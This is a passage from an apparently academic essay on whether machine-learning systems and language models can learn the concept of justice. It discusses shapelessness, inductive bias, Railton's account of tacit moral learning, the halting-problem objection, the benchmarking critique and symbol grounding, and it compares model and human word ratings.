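The evidence for premise 4 is out of date. Sharkey relied partly on robots' inability to understand ordinary language robustly, and Mitchell on the systems of 2022. Neither had seen models that can discuss an unfamiliar moral problem at length and revise an answer when somebody mentions a new fact. Lazar's favourable assessment of such models does not prove that the premise is false, because a model might discuss morality fluently without having humanlike concepts. But defenders of the narrow-classification view now need evidence about current models. Sharkey herself claimed only that robots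 were unlikely to understand human social situations in the near future, and acknowledged that she could not prove it.

Premise 5 applies to language models as much as to Guarini's networks. Broader training does not by itself give a system a body, a stake in the outcome or a commitment to the world beyond its inputs. The disputed questions are whether understanding justice requires these things and whether a system could acquire some of them by other means. If they are required, a language model could judge every new case well and explain each verdict correctly but still not understand justice, because it could still fail to meet Smith's conditions.

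## Whether the cases of justice share a learnable pattern

Breaking an agreement, rigging a trial and hiding the only ladder can all be unjust. Someone who has learned this from examples can recognise a new injustice only if she can find something it has in common with the old ones. Decades before anyone trained a neural network on moral judgments, philosophers disagreed about whether the cases a moral term covers share a pattern that a learner could find.

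### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell opposed the view that value judgments have two parts. On that view, a person who calls an act cruel detects a feature that anybody could detect and then reacts with disapproval. If so, an outsider who did not share the disapproval, or even see its point, could still learn the feature and apply the word "cruel" correctly to new acts. McDowell doubted that an outsider could always do this.

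McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect, a principle that philosophers call supervenience. But supervenience does not imply that all cruel acts are alike in any non-moral respect. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can each be cruel, while a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap is not. In McDowell's view, it may be impossible to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty, which would make "cruel" what philosophers call a "shapeless" term. "Unjust" could be shapeless too. One can say that in every injustice somebody did not get what was due, but "due" already belongs to the vocabulary of justice, so it would not help the outsider.

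McDowell thought that competent speakers apply a moral term to new cases in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of which things are similar. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates this with a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice what they have in common but not know why they count as filial piety, so he would be unable to say which other acts do.

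In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen distinguishes two claims. The first is that the meaning of "cruel" does not contain a non-evaluative description of all cruel acts. This would not be an obstacle for a machine-learning system, which needs a pattern in its inputs rather than a definition. The second, more ambitious claim is that no such description exists, even one that people could discover only by investigation. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the second claim and notes that McDowell himself argued only that supervenience does not rule shapelessness out.

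Defenders of the ambitious claim usually argue from what an outsider could learn. Roberts (2011) argued in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that if there were a non-evaluative pattern, an outsider could learn to mimic insiders' use of a term without engaging with their evaluations, which she found implausible. It is less implausible now that Delphi, trained on other people's labels, has matched human judgments on most unseen examples. But this result does not refute the claim, which concerns all actual and possible cases. A program can do well on everyday cases by relying on features that usually accompany cruelty but do not make an act cruel.

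Väyrynen also points out that the same difficulty arises with non-evaluative concepts. Nobody can easily say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, and "horse" and "red" are also hard to define in other terms. Yet image classifiers learn to recognise horses from labelled photographs. So a system may be able to learn "unjust" from examples even though nobody can define it in non-evaluative terms.

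### Learning from finitely many examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there is a pattern. They begin with the way our moral verdicts change in response to descriptive facts, which can be stated without moral words. Suppose we hear that someone broke a promise, and judge that she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. When we learn that many other people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

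Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue mainly from how people learn concepts. People see only a finite number of examples of a concept, yet can then apply it correctly to new ones. The three philosophers say the best explanation is that the examples have something in common that people have picked up, even if it is very complex and nobody can put it into words.

The cases of justice could share a learnable pattern without all having a single feature in common. Wittgenstein denied that all games have something in common. Suppose that chess and draughts share a feature F₁, draughts and tennis share F₂, and tennis and football share F₃. No feature is present in all four games, but each game has F₁, F₂ or F₃. Critics object that such combinations are too easy to construct, since the four games also share the property of being chess, draughts, tennis or football. But that list gives a learner no way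 to recognise a fifth game, whereas the learner could check whether the fifth game has F₁, F₂ or F₃.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like. If right acts shared no pattern apart from being right, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently. People who defend abortion are challenged to explain how infanticide is different for the same reason: a moral difference between two acts has to come from some other difference between them.

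Tsu collects four replies to the argument from learning:

- Jay Garfield argued that people could learn a common feature only if it were short and clear, and nobody has produced a short, clear account of what games have in common.
- Eleanor Rosch's experiments showed that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins. This suggests that they learn the features of typical birds and not a feature that all birds share.
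- John Horty explains competence with a concept as a grasp of defaults, such as "birds fly", together with the exceptions that defeat them.
- McDowell explains it by a shared way of life, which requires no common feature in the acts themselves.

Garfield's reply is much weaker now, because networks regularly learn patterns that are neither short nor clear. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini observed that a principle as long as one volume of an encyclopaedia would probably be too long for people to reason with consciously. A computer, by contrast, can run an operating system with 200 million lines of code, which would fill about 1,000 volumes. Rosch's and Horty's replies are good objections to the idea that all cases share a feature, but resemblance to typical cases and rules with exceptions are also regularities that a network can learn. Only McDowell's reply gives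 a reason to think that the examples might not be enough, because a learner that lacked people's shared responses would have to reach the same verdicts in some other way.

Tsu's example of jade points to a more practical difficulty. People apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Someone who had seen only jadeite might never guess that nephrite is also jade. Justice could be similar. A system that had learned only from cases about dividing money might be unable to infer that a judge should not hear a case against her own brother.

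The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a related argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. They accept that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. But they think a person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations mattered and other facts strengthened or cancelled them in regular ways. For instance, an agreement supports an equal split in the orchard unless Ana obtained it by threatening Ben. Some critics reply that even wise people are less reliable than this argument assumes, and that their skill can fail in entirely new circumstances. If so, a machine's failure in such circumstances would not by itself show that it lacks a concept people have.

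### A million cases and ten thousand labels

Even if a pattern exists, examples alone do not determine what it is. Suppose a developer describes each case by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was an agreement, whether somebody broke it and whether anyone was in urgent need. This gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. She pays people to label 10,000 of them, just under 1%.

Each of the remaining 1,038,576 cases could be just or unjust, so 2 to the power of 1,038,576 complete labellings fit her data. For any case without a label, exactly half of these labellings make it unjust. A learner that treated them all as equally likely would therefore give every new case a 0.5 probability of being unjust, and more labels would help only with the cases they were attached to.

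A learner must therefore favour some patterns over others before it sees any labels. Computer scientists call such a preference an inductive bias. For example, a learner might consider only rules on which an act is unjust exactly when up to three of the 20 facts have particular values, such as "somebody broke an agreement, everyone had entered it freely, and nobody was in urgent need". There are 9,921 rules of this kind. A rule that is wrong about at least 1% of cases has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ of agreeing with n randomly chosen labels. To be 99% sure that no such rule survives, the developer needs at most this many labels:

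n = (ln 9,921 + ln 100) / 0.01 ≈ 1,381

So 10,000 labels are more than enough, provided one of the 9,921 rules is correct and new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the correct rule depends on a fourth fact, the learner will not find it, however many labels it receives.

Harman and Kulkarni (2011), in *Statistical learning theory as a framework for the philosophy of induction*, explain that a learner with enough labelled cases can reliably find a nearly best rule in a set if and only if the set's VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension measures the richness of a set of rules, and is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For classifiers that add up 20 weighted facts and a constant, it is 21. If there is no limit to the facts that might matter, and the learner does not favour any rules over others, the VC dimension is infinite and no number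 of labelled cases is enough. This is why the open-endedness of justice is a problem for learners, including humans.

A network gets its preferences partly from its design. The developer chooses which facts it receives and how its layers combine them, and this makes some patterns easier to represent than others. The training procedure also contributes. Suppose that in every training case in which Ana breaks an agreement she also wears a red hat, and that in the other cases she does neither. The labels cannot show which of the two makes the act unjust. If a simple classifier starts with all weights at zero, training always changes the two weights by the same amount. With equal numbers of both kinds of case and small steps, both weights reach 3 when the constant is about −2.6. The classifier then gives these probabilities:

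| Ana breaks the agreement | Ana wears a red hat | P(unjust) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.97 |
| no | no | 0.07 |
| yes | no | 0.59 |
| no | yes | 0.59 |

It would therefore classify Ana as unjust for keeping her agreement while wearing a red hat. A learner biased toward using as few facts as possible would have used either the hat or the agreement, with an even chance of using the wrong one.

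Earlier training also gives a system preferences, and for current systems it is probably the most important source of them. A language model trained on a lot of text about promises and hats starts out with weights that make it much easier to connect injustice with broken promises than with hats. This would explain why Delphi needed so few labels.

Researchers can test whether a network's preferences suit moral judgments. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compared a neural network with a simpler, readable model at predicting people's choices in moral dilemmas. The researchers looked for problems on which the network did much better and worked out what they had in common. Adding six features identified this way raised the simple model's accuracy to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's. Giving the network the same features helped only when it had little data, which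 suggests that it learned them by itself when it had more. The network had learned a pattern, and people could afterwards state much of it. But the pattern was in what people chose, and nearly a quarter of the predictions were still wrong.

### Railton on tacit moral learning

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that people's moral competence consists largely of patterns they cannot state. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he compares acquiring this competence with learning a first language. Some societies give children very little explicit instruction in language or morality, and the children still become fluent speakers and develop a sense of right and wrong.

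Railton traces this ability to the way infants represent other people. Animals find their way with one map centred on themselves and another that does not depend on where they are. Infants seem to do something similar with adults. They register whether an adult helps them and whether she is competent and helpful with others, and they use both to decide whom to learn from. They therefore already represent how people treat one another in a way that is not centred only on themselves.

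Children of three or four can also tell moral rules from conventions. If a substitute teacher tells them to raise a hand before speaking, they do it, but if she tells them to jab their neighbour with a pencil first, they refuse. When asked why, they say that it would hurt the other child, not that the class does things differently. They gain nothing by refusing and may get into trouble. If they had learned only to obey people in authority, they would have followed both instructions.

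Adults may rely on similar knowledge. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. No simple principle seems to separate the two cases. Railton found that his students' answers to many such problems were surprisingly coherent if one assumed they were imagining what kind of person would do each act and whether others could trust that person. The students usually said they were following an intuition. But these are observations from his classes, and other explanations are possible.

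Railton thinks neural networks are the first plausible model of this kind of knowledge, because they can store a lot of structured information without storing any principles. In his *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, he noted that nobody has an "ethical algorithm" to program into a machine and asked whether machines could learn the competence instead. He expects that artificial agents that have to cooperate with others would do better if they represented situations impartially, as children do. A machine that looks after an elderly man, for example, may have to judge whether to tell his doctor about a symptom he wants to hide.

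If Railton is right, being unable to state a rule for justice counts no more against a machine than against a person. But his evidence is more encouraging for machines that learn by interacting with others than for classifiers trained on finished verdicts. The children he describes depend on other people, and they learn about causes, intentions and harm while learning about right and wrong. Guarini's networks did neither. Language models are trained on many descriptions of how people deal with one another, but they take no part in those dealings when learning to predict text.

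### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that a machine that has inferred its moral principles from data cannot be a moral agent, whatever those principles are. In his account, moral reasoning means deciding whether an action has some moral property while staying consistent with all of one's earlier commitments. He imagines a military drone that has learned commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has decided to strike an air base when civilians gather next to the base. If it then calculates forever without reaching a new decision, it will carry out the strike without having decided to do so given the new facts.

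Ruling this out would require what Passamonti calls a Moral Checking Machine, which could establish in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. He argues that Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no such machine can exist, so nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide. He considers such a guarantee necessary for moral agency.

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if that program would stop, and stops if it would not. Given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

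This rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can often prove that a particular program always stops. An ordinary classifier has a fixed number of layers, so it gives an answer after a fixed number of additions and multiplications. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, and its developers can limit the number of tokens. The drone's makers could also install a timer that aborts the strike if the drone hasn't decided within two seconds. Passamonti might reply that aborting because of a timer is not a moral decision, but then his objection would be that the drone acts for the wrong reasons, which is unrelated to the halting problem.

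He also assumes that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue. He gives no argument for this, and people sometimes freeze. If moral agency requires a guarantee in advance that the agent will decide, human operators lack moral agency too. If it only requires that the agent does in fact decide, a drone could qualify without anyone having proved that it would. Turing's result also applies to hand-written programs as well as learned ones. Passamonti singles out learned programs because nobody can read their principles, and he leaves open how far his argument applies to hand-written ones.

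A computation can also take too long without running forever. Passamonti cites Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) for the view that moral problems are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them exactly grows unmanageably with their size. This is a more realistic worry, but an agent can often settle for an approximate answer. Stenseke also notes that an agent may be able to extrapolate from sufficiently similar problems even if the exact same one never recurs.

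### Contested concepts

Even a system that finds a pattern faces the difficulty that people disagree about justice. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, as essentially contested. Such a concept stands for something people value, and it has several aspects that they can reasonably rank differently. Gallie imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, not the team that wins most often. Some supporters might care most about speed and others about tactics. Each group calls its own team the true champions, knows that the others disagree and tries to win them over. Gallie thought no general principle could settle such a dispute. He still thought the parties were arguing about the same thing, because they all claim to continue a tradition they admire.

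People could have a dispute of this kind over Ana and Ben, who agreed to go by weight before Ben learned that he needed medicine. If half the labellers stand by the agreement and half think Ana should now give Ben more, a network trained on all the labels together learns only that opinion is evenly split. If the developer adds an input that shows which group each labeller belongs to, the network can learn both patterns and predict each group's verdicts.

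To take part in the dispute, a system would need to learn which reasons each side could give the other, as well as how to predict both groups' verdicts. A person who could predict them but had no idea why either group thought its ranking was better would not understand what they were arguing about. Gallie's account makes learning these reasons seem possible, because the two groups largely agree on which considerations are relevant and disagree about how to rank them.

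### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam to ask whether the way people use a moral word determines what it means. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. People there use "water" to refer to their own liquid, so if they say "water is not H₂O", they are not contradicting people on Earth who say that it is.

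On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to assess actions and decide what to do, just as people on Earth do. But suppose that the consequences of actions guide the use of these words on Earth, while duties guide it on Moral Twin Earth. If "right" worked like "water", the two peoples would mean different things by it and would only seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons found it much more natural to say that the two peoples really disagree about what is right. They concluded that the property that guides people's use of "right" does not determine what the word means.

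One could train one network on Earth's moral verdicts and another on Twin Earth's. The Earth network might classify breaking a promise in order to make other people slightly happier as "right", while the Twin Earth network classifies it as "wrong". Each might predict its own planet's verdicts perfectly. But if the two classifications contradict each other, one must be wrong, so predicting perfectly how people apply a moral word would not guarantee correct moral judgments.

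Some philosophers reply that the two peoples could mean different things by "right" and still disagree about what to do. On this view, each network could have learned what "right" means on its planet, but that would not settle whether to break the promise.

### Use and correctness

The same gap affects the tests that researchers use. A benchmark is a set of test items with a method for scoring a system's answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build one that measures how ethical a system is. Scoring answers as correct assumes that there are moral facts to score them against. Many philosophers reject this view, which is called moral realism. Some think that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the benchmarks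 take moral realism for granted, but they do not try to settle whether it is true.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey that asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for instance passengers or pedestrians, and the young or the old. If someone used the answers as a benchmark, a high score would show that a system agrees on average with the people who answered, but not that those people were right. LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, so dilemmas are poorly suited to a test that needs a correct answer.

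One might object that a program can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns do not exist. The reply is that the pictures do exist, and labels can match them. The other argument, which would apply even if there were moral facts, is that real life contains many rare situations that no test set covers, and that a mistake in some of them could do serious harm.

These arguments are convincing against a company that advertises its product as more ethical because it scored well on a survey, but less so as a proof that no test of moral judgment can be sound. Railton points out that utilitarians, Kantians and pragmatists disagree about the nature of morality but all accept that moral thinking is impartial and treats similar cases alike. A test could check whether a system changes its verdict when Ana and Ben exchange names, without assuming that moral facts exist independently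 of what anybody thinks. It would measure one part of competence with the concept, not how ethical the system is.

Learning how people use the word "just" may or may not teach a system what is just, depending partly on how much of that use it learns. If it learns only verdicts, it learns the opinions of the people who gave them. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that, with some inconsistencies, it tended to reflect the moral principles associated with its labellers' demographic groups. Railton objects to any method that treats ethics as opinion sampling, because average opinion was very different two or three hundred years ago and people now think some of it was wrong.

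But people also use "just" to criticise verdicts, including popular ones. "Everyone here thinks this is just, but it isn't" makes sense. A system that took "just" to mean "what most people call just" would have to treat that sentence as a contradiction, and so would have misunderstood how people use the word. To learn the word's full use, a system would also have to learn how people argue that a verdict should be corrected, for example by pointing to a similar case that got a different verdict or to somebody whose claim everyone had ignored. A system that had learned all this could still be mistaken about what is just, as competent speakers often are.

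## Learning what "justice" means from text alone

A language model's training text contains a vast record of people arguing about justice, but some philosophers and linguists doubt that any amount of text could teach a system what "justice" means. They argue that a learner that met words only alongside other words would find out how words go together but would lack grounding, the connection between a word and what it is about. That connection can run through perception, action, feeling or social practice.

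### Symbols and dictionaries

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, disputes the claim that a computer could understand stories by running the right program. Such a program could read that a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger, and correctly answer that he had not eaten it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside regard one batch as a story and another as questions about it, and they find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

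Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But a system may understand something that its parts do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a case in which each of a person's neurons is conscious. The neurons might understand no English, or only Chinese, while the person they make up understands English well. Similarly, a man who had memorised the rules might not understand Chinese even though the system he is running does.

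Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, illustrated the difficulty with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. A reader who knew no Chinese would look up one string of characters after another without finding what any of them meant. If she already spoke another language, she might eventually work out the meanings, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and her experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way.

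Harnad proposed connecting the most basic words to the senses. To use the word "horse", a learner needs internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which let it tell one horse from another, and detectors for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. Harnad thought neural networks could learn these features. Other words can then get their meaning from descriptions made up of the basic ones. On this account, "unjust" needs no appearance of its own, because it could be defined using words such as "promise", "take" and "share", which depend in turn on words connected to experience. A model trained only on text would have learned many such descriptions, but none of the words in them would be connected to experience.

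In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out that Harnad's original target was programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks too. Harnad later applied his worry to ChatGPT in *Language writ large* (2025). He holds that language models have none of the sensory and motor connections that link people's words to things, and suggests that regularities in human language at a very large scale may explain why the models' output is still coherent.

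### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument directly to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. When Ben tells Ana "we agreed on halves", for instance, he may intend her to hand over another 15 euros. A model trained to predict text is given only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that these do not contain enough information for it to learn the intentions paired with them.

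Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. A notices nothing as long as they exchange small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version works. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it can only send back something vague and enthusiastic. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what A needs.

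Searle assumed that his room would give perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predicted that the answers of a system trained only on text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice in such cases, including ones nobody has written about before. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up with people's new intentions, but the models have learned patterns that extend to new messages. The octopus example can still be used to argue that fluent answers do not amount to understanding, but that is Searle's argument, and the failure with the bear no longer supports it.

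Bender and Koller also limited their claim. They compared learning English from text to learning the programming language Java from code, without ever seeing what a program does. They accepted that a learner could learn part of what the code means if it could interpret the tests often included in code, which state what a program should output for a given input. They also exempted systems trained on tasks that go beyond predicting text and systems that learn from text together with pictures. Their argument therefore covers the first stage of a language model's training, but not necessarily the later ones. It is unclear how much the later stages teach about justice, since a rating records whether somebody liked an answer about Ana and Ben, but not what happened in the orchard.

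Those who doubt that meaning can be learned from text alone also cite the way children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings show that young children need more than exposure to speech, but a learner that takes in far more language than any child might not.

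### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Bender and Koller assume that meaning must link language to something outside it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think this is wrong for many words, including "justice". The word is plainly meaningful, though nobody could point to an object it refers to. Even a treaty, which seems more concrete, remains in force if somebody burns the paper. Nor does a postage stamp need to look like anything in particular. If a country made its stamps from clear glass or issued them only online, people would still recognise them because they know how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery.

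Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts, which is a version of the inferential account of concepts. They draw an analogy with the equation f = m · a. Few people could say what force, mass and acceleration ultimately are, but people can learn from the equation how the three are related, and their thoughts about these quantities are not meaningless.

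Text can reveal these roles because people's concepts influence what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. They also cite experiments in which researchers trained separate models on two languages, matched up the models' word representations, and could then translate between the languages without telling the system which words corresponded. Bender and Koller had discussed the same technique and admitted that if it became as accurate as translation learned from paired texts, it would seem to contradict their view, though they could also conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.

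Harnad's dictionary suggests the objection that a web of relations between words might fit something quite different from what people use the words for. Replacing "kills" with "greets" throughout would not have affected the training of Guarini's small networks. In a large body of text, the swap would be detectable, because greetings often lead to replies and killings lead to funerals. Each additional relation rules out some substitutions, so a model that has learned millions of relations has far fewer ways to be wrong about what "kills" refers to, although the relations still don't connect the word to any actual killing.

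Piantadosi and Hill accept that this connection is part of some concepts. They treat reference as an optional component of a concept's role, more important for "water" than for some others, and allow that text-trained models lack some components. But they deny that anyone can tell from a model's training data alone that it grasps no meanings. They argue that one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Ellie Pavlick similarly argues that informed people can disagree about the role grounding plays in human meaning, so a language model's lack of grounding does not automatically rule it out as a model of the mind. She argues that evidence should settle the question.

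### Reference inherited from other speakers

A second reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that each speaker must establish it personally. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace it. In the other, a student called Luke, who has read a single mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

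Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. He still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he learned it from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to people who can tell the difference. A language model trained only on text is in a position somewhat like Luke's. It has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges, but the word "apples" in its training data came from people who could do both.

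Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. One reason for doubt is that referring may require an intention to use words as others do. They think this intention could be very slight, since young children refer successfully without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether models have it. They also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and gradually learns to converse through it. Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a human who can want to leave it, so this reaction may depend on more than the text he has read.

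The argument transfers less easily to "justice" than to "apple". The history of "Peano" begins with a person and the history of "apple" with fruit, but the history of "justice" does not begin with a comparable object. The Moral Twin Earth case also suggests that whatever guided people's use of a moral word may not be what the word means. A defender of the argument could answer that "justice" still has a history of people making claims against one another, and that a model trained on their arguments uses the word for the same thing they were arguing about.

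Even then, the model would have gained very little understanding. Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he believes about Peano is false. Someone could refer to justice in the same way without knowing why breaking an agreement is unjust. Inherited reference answers the objection that a model's sentences about justice are not about anything, but any further understanding has to be shown by what the model can do with the word.

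Researchers have been divided over the broader question of whether a model trained only on text can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that such a model could do so in a non-trivial sense.

### Apples and justice

If any word can be learned from text alone, "justice" seems a better candidate than "apple". Someone who has only read about apples doesn't know their taste, their weight or the look of a ripe one. Justice has no taste or colour, so it is harder to say what a reader would be missing. Children hear "that's not fair" during disputes, and adults learn much of what they know about contracts, trials and taxes from talk and writing.

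Grounded-cognition theorists disagree. They hold that concepts get their meaning from perception, action and feeling, and that people understand an abstract word by drawing on many kinds of experience. "Justice" might bring to mind the anger of getting a smaller share, a parent cutting a cake or the inside of a courtroom. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) adds that, along with the body, features of the situation and regularities in the environment can help ground concepts.

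Some of the evidence for this view comes from brain imaging. For example, sentences about actions activate brain areas that control movement. But *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) notes that much of this evidence is correlational. The activity might be necessary for understanding, might help without being necessary, or might merely accompany it.

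The comparison with "apple" also leaves out how much justice depends on concrete things. "It was unjust of Ana to keep the apples" is about apples, Ana, Ben and what each of them did. It is hard to see how a model could fully understand the injustice without understanding those. Even if "justice" needs no sensory connection of its own, it may still be hard to learn from text because understanding it depends on so many words that do.

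### Rating words

One way to test what text can teach is to ask people and models the same questions about many words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) did this for 4,442 words, including "justice", with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added Google's PaLM and Gemini.

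The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and about 3,500 participants, and cover 18 dimensions. Seven measure qualities not directly tied to the senses or movement, such as how positive or exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine. Six measure how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five measure how much they experience it through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head. Each model received the same instructions as the human participants and rated the words in four separate rounds. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if the model and the people put the words in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

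| Ratings compared (2023 version) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven other dimensions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and motor dimensions | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Legs and feet | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models' ratings of how positive a word is had correlations above 0.90 with people's ratings. Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as another individual's did. The four models did as well as people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven other dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's.

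This suggests that text-trained models can learn the evaluative side of "justice", including that people regard it as good, better than they can learn which bodily experiences go with it. It does not suggest that models have an advantage with abstract words in general. The 2023 version found slightly lower correlations for abstract words than for concrete ones, with medians of 0.56 and 0.65 for GPT-4, and the later analysis found no clear overall effect of concreteness.

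However, the ratings measure knowledge about experience, not experience itself. A model could learn from novels and news reports that people feel injustice in the stomach, and rate the word accordingly without having that sensation. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that further training on a portion of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's sensory and motor ratings of other words. That training consists of words and numbers, so it gives the model no new contact with the world. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the related difficulty that language may already contain so much sensory information that one cannot cleanly separate what people learn from it and what they learn from their senses.

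### What comes to mind

Asking people to rate a word tells them which aspect of it to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 language models what words brought to mind, repeating two experiments that psychologists had done with people. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

In the first experiment, each model gave four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and repeated the exercise ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory or motor, internal states and emotions, social, and verbal associations. For "justice", the answers "a judge's hammer", "anger", "people sharing" and "law" might each fall into a different category. The researchers calculated the share of each noun's answers in each category, then correlated the models'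 shares with people's across all the nouns.

The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer internal states and emotions. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model reached 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people. Human coders checked three of the models in the first experiment and got nearly the same results as the automatic sorting.

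The comparison with groups of people makes the gap look larger than it would be for an individual. In the second experiment about 30 people answered for each word, and averaging their answers removes most individual differences. If a group of n people has reliability R, a standard formula for the correlation r between two individuals is:

r = R / (n − (n − 1)R) = 0.909 / (30 − 29 × 0.909) ≈ 0.25

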